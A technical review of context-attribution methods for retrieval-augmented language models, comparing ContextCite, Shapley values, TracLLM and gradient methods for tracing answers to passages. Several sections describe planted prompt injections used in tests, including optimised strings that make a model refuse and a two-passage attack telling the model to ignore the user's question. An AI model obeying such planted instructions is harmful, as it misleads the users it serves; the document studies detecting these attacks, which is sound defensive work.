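Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on answers from Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. They used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. Contexts average 42 sentences in HotpotQA and 32 in CNN DailyMail, a set of news articles to summarise. In TyDi QA, where each question comes with a whole Wikipedia article, contexts average 166 sentences and the longest has 872. They scored each sentence of an answer separately, with 32, 64, 128 or 256 ablations. They measured the LDS and the top-k log-probability drop for k of 1, 3 and 5.

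The baselines were leave-one-out, average attention weights, the size of the gradient, and the similarity between each context sentence and the answer. With only 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat all of them, and more ablations improved it further. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. The same tests on Mistral-7B and a more limited test on Llama-3-70B gave similar results.

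Both metrics favour removal-based methods such as ContextCite. The comparison with leave-one-out also depends on the length of the context. For an average TyDi QA article, ContextCite uses 32 ablations, while exact leave-one-out needs 166. For an average news article, leave-one-out also needs only about 32. It needs similarly few runs for a RAG system that puts ten or twenty whole documents in its prompt. In such cases, the reason to prefer ContextCite is how it handles redundancy, which these experiments did not test separately.

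Some individual fits were also poor, which the average results don't show. Cohen-Wang and colleagues plotted predicted against actual logits for 16 random examples from each of three datasets, with 256 ablations per example. The rank correlations ranged from 0.75 to 0.99 for the news summaries and from 0.77 to 0.99 for TyDi QA. For Natural Questions, the two lowest were 0.37 and 0.47. The surrogate therefore usually described the model's behaviour well, but someone investigating a single wrong answer could easily have one of the exceptions. The LDS was lower when the passages were single words, either because an answer depends on many words or because words interact more strongly than sentences.

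Low scores are as hard to interpret as they are with leave-one-out. In one example, Llama-3-8B correctly answered that the Australian politician Robert Askin represented the Liberal Party. The article's opening sentence, which states this fact, had the highest score, but it was only 0.0391. The model may have known the answer from training, or other sentences about Askin and the Liberals may have been enough without this one. The score can't be used to tell which explanation is right, and in a later test, ContextCite did no better than chance at recognising when a model had answered from memory.

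### One planted text at a time

ContextCite's most cited result as an investigative tool comes from a test with prompt injections. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that it ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time. Their appendix describes three separate experiments, each with one injected text per context.

| Model | Type of injection | Successful attacks tested | Ranked first | In the top three |
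|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Handwritten instruction | 20 | 90% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | Optimised characters | 22 | 85% | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B | Optimised text around an instruction | 91 | 98.9% | 100% |

Each handwritten attack was a sentence inserted into a Wikipedia article. One, for example, told the model to answer a question about the *Transformers* comics by discussing the transformer architecture. In the second experiment, an algorithm searched for a short string of characters that would make the model refuse to summarise an article, and about 2% of 1,000 attempts succeeded. The third used an existing attack that surrounds an instruction with text optimised to make the model follow it. The 95% figure matches the rate across all 133 cases combined, more than two thirds of which came from the third experiment. The rate was lower in both experiments with Phi-3-mini.

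The appendix describes the contexts in the second experiment as long but gives no lengths, so it is hard to tell how many other sentences they contained besides the injected text. The test also has no baseline, and leave-one-out should do well too when there is one injected text and no second passage that could produce the same answer. The results show that ContextCite can find a single strong cause, but they don't cover an attacker who plants several passages.

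In one failure, the injected sentence told the model to mention 10-ball in an answer about a pool player. The model took most of its answer from the article and changed one detail, and the injected sentence did not rank first. It would make sense to trace such a change by scoring only the words "10-ball" instead of the whole answer.

In another case, ContextCite attributed the model's refusal to summarise an article on Tupper Lake, New York, to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire. The test counted this as an error because the researchers had expected ContextCite to identify their optimised string. But the model refused even without that string, so ContextCite had probably found the real cause.

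### Checking answers and pruning contexts

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to check answers. They gave Llama-3-8B a shortened context and asked whether its earlier answer followed from that context. For Natural Questions, the context contained only the highest-scoring sentences, and for HotpotQA, it contained every document with at least one of those sentences. This predicted correctness somewhat better than using the full context, improving AUC, a measure of how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, by at most 5%.

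In a related experiment, the model answered the question again from a context shortened in the same way. Its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, rose by up to 3.1% on HotpotQA and 1.3% on Natural Questions, but fell slightly when the shortened context had too few sentences. The ContextCite paper suggests that shortening the context helps when the model has found the right sentences but irrelevant text distracts it.

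Neither use protects much against false documents. If the model repeated a false passage, that passage probably scores among the highest. The answer then passes the check because it follows from the passage, and pruning keeps the error while removing text that might contradict it.

### Choosing the removals more carefully

Later work keeps the basic idea but changes either the choice of ablations or the formula. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* keeps the linear formula but uses earlier results to decide what to remove next. Its method, CAMAB, estimates each passage's weight and tracks the uncertainty of that estimate. In every round, it draws a random set of weights consistent with these estimates, keeps only the passages whose drawn weights are positive, and updates the estimates with the result. Passages that seem unhelpful are left out of most later tests, so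 more of the testing goes to the promising ones.

With 40 runs per answer on Llama-3.1-8B, CAMAB had a top-1 log-probability drop of 0.521 on HotpotQA, against 0.429 for ContextCite, and 0.596 against 0.429 on TyDi QA. The paper suggests that LASSO needs more ablations to select passages reliably. These are solid gains on a random subset of 10,000 examples per dataset, though ContextCite was fitted to a somewhat different measure of the answer's probability. The baselines did not include exact leave-one-out, which would take about 40 runs on an average HotpotQA context. No method can beat its top-1 drop.

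*Training a Utility-based Retriever Through Shared Context Attribution for Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2025) uses a variant to train a retriever. It fits a ridge regression to random removals from ten passages and trains the retriever with the resulting scores. Ridge regression shrinks weights without setting them to zero. AT2, the method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), learns one surrogate for all examples instead of fitting a new one to each answer.

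### Adding interactions to the formula

Adding terms for combinations of passages addresses the linearity problem more directly. Let a be 1 when passage A is present and 0 when it is absent, and define b the same way for passage B. The following formula reproduces all four logits in the medicine example, apart from rounding.

g = −2.9 + 4.8a + 4.9b − 4.6ab

When both A and B are present, the negative last term cancels most of the second passage's contribution, which shows that the two are redundant. For F and G, the individual weights are zero and the combined term is +5.1. An investigator can see from these terms that both A and B must be deleted to remove their effect, but that deleting either F or G is enough.

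The difficulty is the number of possible terms, since 100 sentences form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, assume that only a few combinations matter and choose the ablations with a scheme borrowed from error-correcting codes, which lets them decode the important combinations from the results. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way term contained exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. Across three datasets, SPEX predicted the effects of random ablations up to 20% better than methods that score each input separately. But it needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 inputs, and it can fail if many combinations matter.

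Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut the number of runs by a factor of about ten. They noticed that when a large combination of inputs matters, smaller combinations of the same inputs usually matter too. Boosted decision trees, which build up a prediction one split at a time, learn this kind of structure well. ProxySPEX fits these trees to random ablations and then extracts the important combinations. On four datasets, including HotpotQA contexts with 64 to 128 sentences, it predicted the model's output about 15% to 25% better than LASSO. LASSO stopped improving as the number of ablations grew, which suggests that the missing interactions limited it, rather than a shortage of data.

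ProxySPEX still needs many model runs for long contexts. Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n ablations for n inputs, which comes to roughly 1,300 to 5,300 runs for 100 sentences, or 70 to 270 for ten whole documents. The five passages in the medicine example have only 32 possible combinations, so the investigator can test them all.

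## Averaging over combinations: Shapley values and TracLLM

Testing all 32 combinations of the five passages gives the investigator 32 probabilities. The Shapley value is a rule for converting these into one score per passage. Lloyd Shapley introduced it to game theory in 1953 as a way to divide what a group earns together among its members. Here the members are the passages, and the quantity divided is the increase in the probability of the recorded answer.

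### How the Shapley value divides the credit

Imagine that the passages enter an empty prompt one at a time, in random order. Each passage gets credit for the change in the answer's probability when it enters, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. With n passages, and v(S) for the probability of the recorded answer when the prompt contains only the passages in S,

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

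The sum runs over every set S that doesn't include passage i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the passages in S enter before i.

In the medicine example, A enters before B in half of all orders and raises the probability of "80 mg." from 0.05 to 0.87, a gain of 0.82. In the other half, B is already there and A adds only 0.02. A's Shapley value is the average, 0.42. B's is the average of 0.83 and 0.03, or 0.43, and C, D and E get zero. The values add up to 0.85, the full change from 0.05 to 0.90. Shapley values always add up to the full change, because every order starts with the empty prompt and ends with the full one.

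*MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) lists this as one of four requirements for a fair rule. The others are that interchangeable passages get equal scores, that a passage with no effect in any combination gets zero, and that when two measurements are added together, each passage's scores for them are added too. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets all four. Leave-one-out fails the first, since its scores add up to 0.05 for A and B and to 1.70 for F and G.

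Nematov, Kalai and colleagues write in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) that RAG generally violates these requirements because passages interact. This looks like a misunderstanding, because the requirements concern how a rule divides the credit, and the Shapley value meets them no matter how the passages interact.

Interactions between passages limit how much a single score can show. F and G, which produce the false dose only together, get 0.425 each, almost the same as A and B. As with ContextCite, the scores don't show whether deleting one passage is enough. Leave-one-out can help. A leave-one-out score far below the Shapley value (0.02 against 0.42 for A) points to redundancy, and one far above it (0.85 against 0.425 for F) means that the passage works only in combination with others.

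For two influential passages, the Shapley value equals the coin-toss average that ContextCite would give if it used plain probabilities. With more copies, the two values differ. If any one of five copies is enough, a given copy matters in only one coin-toss ablation out of 16, but in a random order it enters before the other four one time in five. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.17, compared with 0.05 for the coin-toss average, and is easier to distinguish from noise.

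### Sampling random orderings

An exact calculation needs the answer's probability for every combination of passages, which takes 1,024 runs for ten passages and more than 10¹⁵ for fifty. Researchers therefore usually estimate the values by sampling. They shuffle the passages, add them to the prompt one by one, record how much each passage changes the probability, and average each passage's changes over M orderings. This takes about M × n runs for n passages. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses the values to decide which passages to keep in a prompt, samples 50 orderings for contexts of about ten passages. That takes up to 500 runs, about half as many as the exact calculation. Sampling reduces the number of runs much more for longer contexts.

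Sampling too few orderings gives poor results when passages are redundant. With five copies of a false passage, each ordering gives nearly all the credit to whichever copy comes first. Five orderings therefore credit only 3.4 of the five copies on average, while 20 credit nearly all five. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they planted a hidden instruction five times in long documents. The precision of sampled Shapley values was 0.68 to 0.79 with five orderings, depending on the dataset, and 0.93 to 0.98 with 20.

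But 20 orderings of a long document take a lot of computation. The stories in NarrativeQA, one of the three datasets, average about 18,400 words, or 184 passages of 100 words each. Twenty orderings require almost 3,700 runs, and the average run covers half the story. Doubling the number of passages doubles both the number of runs and the average prompt length, so the computation grows with the square of the number of passages. On a server with four A100 graphics processors, tracing one answer took 4,280 seconds, or about 71 minutes.

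### TracLLM: searching by groups

TracLLM avoids most of this work by scoring groups of passages and discarding the unpromising ones early. The investigator chooses K, the number of passages to name.

1. Cut the context in half, then cut the halves in half, and so on until there are more than K groups. With 200 passages and K = 5, this gives eight groups of 25.
2. Score each group as if it were a single passage, for example by its Shapley value.
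3. Keep the K groups with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Split each remaining group in half and return to step 2. Stop when every remaining group is a single passage.

In the medicine example with K = 2, the starting groups could be A and B together, and C, D and E each alone. The first group scores 0.85 and the others zero. The search keeps the pair and one irrelevant passage, then splits the pair. A now scores 0.42 and B 0.43, so the search selects both. If A and B had started in different groups, each group would have scored about as much as its false passage does alone, and the search would have kept both. AttriBoT's grouping step can lose one of them in that case because it scores groups by leave-one-out.

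With 200 passages, the search takes at most 58 runs per ordering across all its rounds, instead of 200. The prompts also get shorter as the search discards passages, so the model processes about a ninth as much text. The total amount of text grows in proportion to the number of passages instead of its square.

On NarrativeQA, TracLLM took 645 seconds per answer, against 4,280 for Shapley values with 20 orderings, and was about equally precise. (The paper's running text gives slightly different times, 652 and 4,564 seconds.) The speedup was much smaller for RAG contexts with 50 retrieved passages, where TracLLM took 96 to 144 seconds and sampled Shapley values took 206 to 304, again with about the same precision. Wang and colleagues estimate that TracLLM is 18 times faster for a context of 40,000 words, but this figure comes from a single example.

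These times are acceptable for investigating a known failure but too long for checking every answer while users wait. In a later paper, *AttnTrace*, Wang and colleagues themselves describe hundreds of seconds per answer as slow.

### Averaging the largest contributions and combining methods

TracLLM changes the scores in two ways. Wang and colleagues argue that a plain average gives too little credit to passages that work only in combination. F adds nothing in the half of all orderings where it enters before G, and these zeros pull its average down. TracLLM therefore averages only the largest 20% of each passage's contributions. The following table shows how this changes the scores when the number of orderings is large. The first column of scores is the effect of each passage alone, after subtracting the 0.05 that comes from memory.

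| Passage | Alone | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Largest 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, where A or B is enough | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| F, which needs G | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.85 |
| One of five copies, any of which is enough | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The new scores are high in all three situations, but they no longer add up to the full change, and they exaggerate noise. For example, if an irrelevant passage's measured contributions vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, the largest fifth of them average about 0.07. This hardly affects the ranking as long as the responsible passages score much higher. In most tests the new scores improved precision and recall only slightly, but with five planted passages per question on Natural Questions, they raised precision from as low as 0.78 to 0.90.

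TracLLM also runs its search three times, once each with single text contribution, leave-one-out and Shapley values. It doubles the leave-one-out scores, then gives each passage the highest of its three scores. Wang and colleagues tested this with one, three and five planted instructions. They split some of the instructions so that the false answer appeared in the next passage. None of the three methods was always best, and the combination did about as well as the best one or better.

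Taking the maximum could mislead when the model can partly answer from memory. Suppose it gives the recorded answer a probability of 0.70 without any passages, and two passages together raise this to 0.98. Any irrelevant passage then scores about 0.70 alone. The two relevant passages get at most 0.28 from their Shapley values and 0.56 from doubled leave-one-out, so they may not stand out. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring the answer's probability without any context to see whether memory contributed. Subtracting that probability from the single-passage scores would also fix this problem.

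### What the guarantee assumes

Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM with Shapley values identifies every responsible passage if the model gives the recorded answer exactly when all passages in some set are in the prompt, or exactly when at least one of them is. The proof also requires K to be at least the size of the set. It uses exact Shapley values and replaces the answer's probability with a score of 1 if the model writes the recorded answer and 0 otherwise.

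A group with no members of the set never changes the answer, so its Shapley value is zero. A group with at least one member changes the answer in some order, so its value is above zero. If one member is enough, this happens when the group enters first, and if all are needed, when it enters last. No more than K groups can contain members, so TracLLM keeps all of them in every round.

Both medicine cases fit these assumptions if the model always writes the most probable answer. Either A or B is enough on its own, while F and G are both needed. The assumptions fail if the retriever also returns a copy of G, the passage with the wrong tablet strength, because the false dose then requires F and either copy. If F and one copy start in the same group, that group is enough to produce the false dose. The other copy never changes the answer, so its score is zero and the search can discard it. An operator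 who then deletes the copy that TracLLM identified will still get the false dose, from F and the copy it missed.

The assumptions can also fail when the model answers from memory, because they require that it not give the answer without the responsible passages. In tests with planted false passages, the model gave the false answer without them for 5% of Natural Questions, 9% of MS MARCO questions and 17% of HotpotQA questions. Some of these answers may have come from other retrieved passages, which would then belong to the responsible set. But if an answer came from memory alone, there is no responsible set, and the top five passages are arbitrary. In the tests with hidden instructions, the model never gave the false answers without the attack.

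In practice, TracLLM uses probabilities and sampled orderings, so irrelevant groups rarely score exactly zero. Some passages also lower the answer's probability. If A shares a group with a passage that gives the correct dose, their effects may partly cancel, and the search could discard the group. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, so confidence in TracLLM must rest mostly on experiments. Wang and colleagues conclude that an attacker would find it hard to plant passages that work and still escape detection, but this follows only for attacks that fit one of the two patterns.

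The investigator also doesn't know in advance how large K should be. If K is too large, the list includes passages that didn't contribute to the answer, and if it is too small, the list omits some that did. To handle a K that is too small, Wang and colleagues suggest deleting the listed passages, checking whether the model still gives the same answer, and running the search again if it does. With ten planted instructions and K = 5, this took 2.11 searches on average, with a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.80.

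### Two planted passages that work only together

Wang and colleagues also tested two attacks that each need two passages. In one, the first passage gave Bob's favourite phrase as "No idea.", and the second told the model to ignore the user's question and output Bob's favourite phrase. In the other, the first passage gave the correct answer but added that an entertainment magazine had published a different one, and the second told the model to answer from the magazine. The attacks succeeded on GPT-4o-mini in 65% and 75% of cases.

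GPT-4o-mini is a closed model, so the researchers did not use its token probabilities. They had it answer again from each reduced context and used BLEU, a score for overlapping word sequences, to measure how closely the new answer matched the recorded one.

| Attack | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's favourite phrase | Single text contribution | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Bob's favourite phrase | TracLLM | 0.43 | 0.95 |
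| Entertainment magazine | Single text contribution | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Entertainment magazine | TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.91 |

TracLLM named five passages when the attacker had planted two, so for the magazine attack its precision could not exceed 0.40.

The results show that TracLLM can trace jointly responsible passages, even without access to probabilities, but not that this requires Shapley values. The only baseline was single text contribution, which fails on pairs of such passages by design. Leave-one-out, already one of TracLLM's three methods, should do well on them.

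### Shapley values for ordinary retrieved passages

Nematov and colleagues tested Shapley values without an attacker. They used 100 questions each from Natural Questions and BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, with ten passages per question, five of them relevant. With so few passages, they could calculate exact Shapley values from the answer's log-probability. They also tried every combination to find the two to five passages whose removal together lowered the log-probability the most, and checked how many of these each method ranked at the top.

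On Natural Questions, exact Shapley values found 70% to 80% of these passages, depending on the model and the number removed. Leave-one-out found 52% to 62%. ContextCite with 100 ablations found 73% to 82%, beating exact Shapley values in some settings and falling slightly behind in others. On average, it did about as well with about a tenth of the runs. Kernel SHAP was nearly as good, and sampling random orderings with the same number of runs was less accurate than either. These results give little reason to calculate exact values for a context of this size.

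Nematov and colleagues then wrote questions about fictional places and people, 20 for each of three relationships between passages. When two passages gave the same information in different words, the one that came first in the prompt scored higher, even after the researchers swapped them. They call this a position bias. In their published example, though, the model's answer also changed with the order, describing a greeting as "touching elbows" when that wording came first and as "the elbow-touch greeting" when the other passage came first. The scores may have correctly identified the passage whose wording the model copied. Either way, the second passage can look less important to an investigator than it is.

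When two passages each contributed half of the answer, all the methods found both. But the scores resembled those for duplicate passages, so an investigator couldn't tell the two cases apart.

The third relationship was a two-step inference. One passage named the most popular actor on a fictional planet, and another gave that actor's salary. In principle, the model needed both passages to answer a question about the salary of the most popular actor. All the methods gave much more credit to the passage with the salary, whichever passage came first. Nematov and colleagues treat this as the methods' failure to recognise the linking passage, but the scores may also reflect how the model behaves. If the prompt gives only one actor's salary, the model can guess that this is the most popular actor, but it can't guess the salary from the name. In that case, the two passages don't fit TracLLM's assumption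 that every member of the set is needed. An investigator who reads only the top-scoring passage will miss any error in the linking passage.

*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* found no general preference for early passages when it shuffled ten short passages. This doesn't contradict the near-duplicate result, because it averages over passages with different content. The paper used a stabilised version of Kernel SHAP with about ten runs per passage. The scores were nearly binary, with a few high and the rest close to the bottom.

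The same experiments compared these scores with the retriever's ranking. The retriever's top-ranked passage was not among the three most influential for 16% to 77.5% of questions, depending on the dataset and models. A random ranking of ten passages would give 70%. An investigator who starts at the top of the retriever's list may therefore do no better than chance.

MaxShapley uses Shapley values to divide payments among the publishers whose pages a search engine draws on. A language model splits the answer into key points and rates how well each passage supports each point. The value of a set of passages is the best rating any of them gets for each point, averaged over the points. This makes exact Shapley values easy to calculate. If two passages support a point with ratings of 1.0 and 0.6, they share the first 0.6 equally and the stronger one gets the remaining 0.4, for final scores of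 0.7 and 0.3. On 100 multi-step questions with six passages each, the top-scoring passages largely matched those that people had marked as relevant. The method used about 5% of the tokens that a full Shapley calculation needed.

The full calculation used for comparison generated a new answer for every combination and had a language model grade it, but the grades were inconsistent. Two answers with the same meaning received average grades of 0.3 and 1.0. Patel and colleagues avoid this problem by never removing passages, but MaxShapley therefore measures corroborative attribution, which can credit passages that the model ignored and usually misses hidden instructions.

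## Reading gradients

ContextCite and TracLLM need dozens of runs because each run tests only one combination of passages. A gradient method scores every token in the prompt after one forward and one backward pass. It needs the model's weights, so it works only on open models.

A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a vector of a few thousand numbers. The gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to that embedding is a list of slopes, one per number. A slope of 0.3 means raising the number by 0.01 would raise the log-probability by about 0.003. The backward pass computes these slopes for all tokens at once by applying the chain rule from the output back through every layer.

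An investigator wants one score per passage instead of thousands of slopes per token. Cohen-Wang and colleagues added up the absolute values of each token's slopes, which gives the ℓ₁-norm of its gradient, and then added up the tokens in the passage:

sᵢ = Σ ‖ ∂ log p(R | C, Q) / ∂xₜ ‖₁, summed over the tokens t in passage i

Here xₜ is the embedding of token t. This score has been a standard baseline since 2024. Wang and colleagues use the gradient of the plain probability, which multiplies every score by the same factor and so leaves the ranking unchanged. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried the ℓ₂-norm, which did slightly worse, and gradient times input, the dot product of each gradient with its embedding, which also did worse.

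Taking absolute values discards the direction of the effect, so a passage with the correct dose, which makes "80 mg." less likely, can score as high as a passage with the false dose.

### A flat slope under an important passage

A gradient describes the effect of very small changes to the prompt, but removing a passage is a large change. In the earlier case where the retriever returns A but not B, removing A lowers the probability of "80 mg." from 0.87 to 0.05. Suppose the investigator fades A in by multiplying its embeddings by a strength that rises from 0 to 1, and the probability follows an S-shaped curve.

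| Strength of A | Probability of "80 mg." | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.0007 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 4.1 |
| 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.0007 |

Gradient times input measures only the slope in the last row. Its estimate of how much removing A would lower the probability is 0.0007, but the true drop is 0.82. Because of this problem, called saturation, a passage on storage with a slope of 0.001 would rank above A. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a similar example, with a true change of 0.993 and a local slope of 0.034. The ℓ₁-norm may be larger because it also includes slopes in directions unrelated to fading A out, so it doesn't measure the effect of removing A either.

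Redundancy is a separate problem. When B is also in the context, even a slope that perfectly predicted the effect of removing A would be no more useful than leave-one-out.

### Why long contexts make gradients noisy

Wang and colleagues found that gradients did worse than removal methods at tracing answers in long contexts, which they attribute to noise. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) likewise describes plain gradient maps as often too noisy to locate the relevant input. Part of the noise arises because, in a network with many layers, the gradient can change abruptly between two almost identical inputs, so its value at one point may be close to arbitrary.

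Summing makes this worse because absolute values can't cancel out, so every irrelevant token adds something to its passage's score. Suppose the false passage has 30 tokens, two with a gradient norm of 0.3 and the rest with 0.01, for a score of 0.88. An irrelevant passage with 120 tokens at 0.01 each scores 1.20 and ranks first. Averaging over tokens would fix this case, but it would also lower the score of a long document that has only one decisive sentence. With more passages, noise is also more likely to push an irrelevant one to the top.

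SmoothGrad is a simple way to reduce noise in the gradient. It adds small random changes to the embeddings, computes the gradient for each altered copy, and averages the results. It doesn't reduce saturation, because all the copies stay close to the original prompt.

### Integrated gradients and relevance propagation

Integrated gradients address saturation by averaging the slope over the whole path from a baseline to the actual prompt. With f for the model's output, x for the actual embeddings and x′ for the baseline, the score for embedding coordinate j is

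IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xⱼ dα

In the table, the slope averages 0.82 over ten evenly spaced strengths from 0.05 to 0.95. This matches the true effect of removing A, because the average includes the steep middle of the curve. The scores of all tokens add up to the difference between the outputs for the prompt and the baseline. If the baseline blanks out all the passages, A and B increase in strength together and share the credit, much as with Shapley values.

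The result depends on the baseline, and no choice is obviously right. Researchers use zeros, an average embedding or a sample from real data, among other options. The embeddings between the baseline and the real prompt also don't correspond to any text, so the model may behave oddly on them.

Integrated gradients has had mixed results in tests. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses gradients to decide how to steer a model's behaviour, found it the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried. *Noiser* (2025) compared methods by how much the prediction changed when the highest-scoring tokens were partly masked. On one set of prompts, integrated gradients did better than gradient times input for Llama 3 8B (3.66 against 1.94) but worse for Gemma 2 2B (0.95 against 2.29). Neither result concerns retrieved passages.

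Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the model's output score and divides it among the units of the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed. It repeats this down to the input tokens. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that the total stays the same at every layer. Software can do this in one backward pass with modified gradient rules, so LRP requires much less computation than integrated gradients.

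In a purely linear network, LRP gives exactly the leave-one-out scores. Transformers also multiply quantities together, and the way LRP divides credit between the factors is partly arbitrary. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with AttnLRP, which splits the credit for a product equally between its two factors. If a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 as (2 × 3) × 4, the three inputs get 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they get 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives each input 24 in both cases, because setting any of them to zero reduces the product from 24 to zero.

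Later, You and colleagues tested BERT, a small text classifier, on film reviews. AttnLRP agreed less well with leave-one-out than a simpler rule that treats the attention weights as fixed. This result is useful evidence about the approximation, but agreement with leave-one-out isn't always desirable, because it would mean giving A and B scores near zero.

Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Switching methods may therefore change the ranking substantially.

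### From PECoRe to MIRAGE

Many tokens in an answer have little to do with the context, so PECoRe finds the ones that do depend on it before computing any attributions. Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) adapted it to RAG as MIRAGE in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*.

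1. Run the model on the recorded answer with all the passages in the prompt, and again with none.
2. For each answer token, compute the KL divergence between the two distributions over next tokens.
3. Flag the tokens whose divergence is at least one standard deviation above the average for that answer.
4. For each flagged token y, find the token y′ that the model would have written there without the passages.
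5. Score every context token j by the gradient of the difference between the two probabilities, both computed with the passages present:

aⱼ = ‖ ∂[ p(y) − p(y′) ] / ∂xⱼ ‖₂

6. Keep the highest-scoring 5% of context tokens, or the top three, and cite the passages that contain them.

Suppose that without the passages, the model would have answered "40 mg." The divergence is about 2.5 for "80" and close to zero for "mg" and the full stop. The average is 0.8 and the standard deviation 1.2, so only "80" passes the threshold of 2.0. MIRAGE then looks for context tokens that make "80" more likely relative to "40", and ignores those that only make a number likely.

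The flagging step works even when A and B are redundant because it removes the whole context. The gradient step leaves both in place, so saturation can still distort the ranking.

The threshold is relative, which can mislead. If eight of ten answer tokens have a divergence of 2.5 and two have zero, the threshold is 3.0 and MIRAGE flags nothing, although the answer depends heavily on the context. It can also flag a token in an answer that came almost entirely from the model's memory, if that token shifted more than the others. Qi and colleagues also tested a fixed threshold, but setting it requires labelled examples.

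The published formula also fails when the passages only make the model more confident in a token it would have written anyway. In that case y and y′ are the same, so every score is zero. PECoRe has an option that avoids this by taking the gradient of the divergence itself.

Sarti and colleagues tested PECoRe on English–French translation with two OpusMT models and mBART-50. They used 250 examples from film subtitles and 400 manually written ones, in which people had marked the words that depended on earlier sentences and the cues that determined how to translate them. Gradient norms were the most robust method for finding the cues, but their accuracy varied widely between examples. On the subtitles, the larger OpusMT model translated the ambiguous word correctly in 83% of cases, but it needed the context to do so in only 58% of cases. In the other correct cases, it would have chosen the right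 word without the context.

The unlabelled examples are more like an investigation of a model's mistakes. In one, a model translated the rugby score "26-00" as "26:00", and PECoRe traced the colon to "10:00", a starting time in the previous sentence. In another, Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, gave the wrong age for a fictional church, and PECoRe traced the answer to the building date in the context. In both cases, the traced text was accurate but the model misused it.

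### Agreement with people and with an entailment model

Qi and colleagues first tested MIRAGE on XOR-AttriQA, a set of questions in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu. The answers came from a small multilingual RAG model, and people had labelled which passages supported them. The dataset didn't record the order of the passages, so the researchers shuffled them up to 200 times until the model reproduced the labelled answer. This worked for 1,144 of 4,720 test examples.

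| Method | Average agreement with people |
|---|---|
| MIRAGE, fixed threshold | 86.7% |
| MIRAGE, relative threshold | 83.4% |
| Entailment model, text translated into English | 84.2% |
| Entailment model, original languages | 68.0% |

The MIRAGE figures are for the top 5% of context tokens. The entailment model, TRUE, has 11 billion parameters and judges whether one text implies another.

It's unclear how much the gradients contributed. In a separate test on the full dataset, Qi and colleagues put one passage at a time in the prompt and used only the flagging step. Agreement was 86.9% with the fixed threshold and 82.7% with the relative one, almost the same as before. The two tests used different examples, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the agreement came from removing the context.

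The second test used ELI5, a set of questions from a Reddit forum that call for long answers, with five retrieved passages per question. Two models wrote answers with citations. The researchers then deleted the citations, ran MIRAGE on the same answers, and used TRUE to grade both sets of citations.

| Model | Citations from | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | The model itself | 41.4 | 24.3 | 30.6 |
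| Zephyr 7B | MIRAGE | 44.7 | 46.5 | 45.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | The model itself | 37.9 | 19.8 | 26.0 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | MIRAGE | 26.2 | 29.1 | 27.6 |

MIRAGE clearly did better for Zephyr. For LLaMA 2, it gained recall but lost precision.

The labels in both tests are corroborative, marking whether a passage supports the statement, whereas MIRAGE is a contributive method, meant to identify the passages the model used. Even a perfect contributive method would lose points whenever the model misread a passage or answered from memory when it had a supporting passage.

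In one example, an answer named a website, Science ABC, as the origin of a claim about overbooked flights. MIRAGE cited two passages because both contained the site's name, but only one supported the claim. The other may well have made the name more likely, so the citation could correctly identify a cause of the answer. In the medicine example, MIRAGE could cite an accurate passage about 80 mg tablets in the same way.

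Another example is harder to interpret. Zephyr wrote that entering a code on the keypad can prevent false alarms, while the passage described using the code to stop an alarm that had already gone off. MIRAGE cited nothing, which Qi and colleagues count as a success because the passage doesn't support the answer. But Zephyr may have taken the keypad detail from the passage and misread the rest. If so, a contributive method should have cited the passage. Removing it and measuring the change in the answer's probability would have helped settle this.

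### Later work on retrieved text

Gradient scores have mostly served as a baseline since then. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* tested the ℓ₁-norm of the gradient on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, with 400 examples from each of four datasets. This score consistently did worse than the paper's own attention-based method on both the top-5 log-probability drop and the LDS. Both metrics favour methods trained on ablations, and the paper's method was trained that way, but gradients also did poorly in Wang and colleagues' tests with planted passages.

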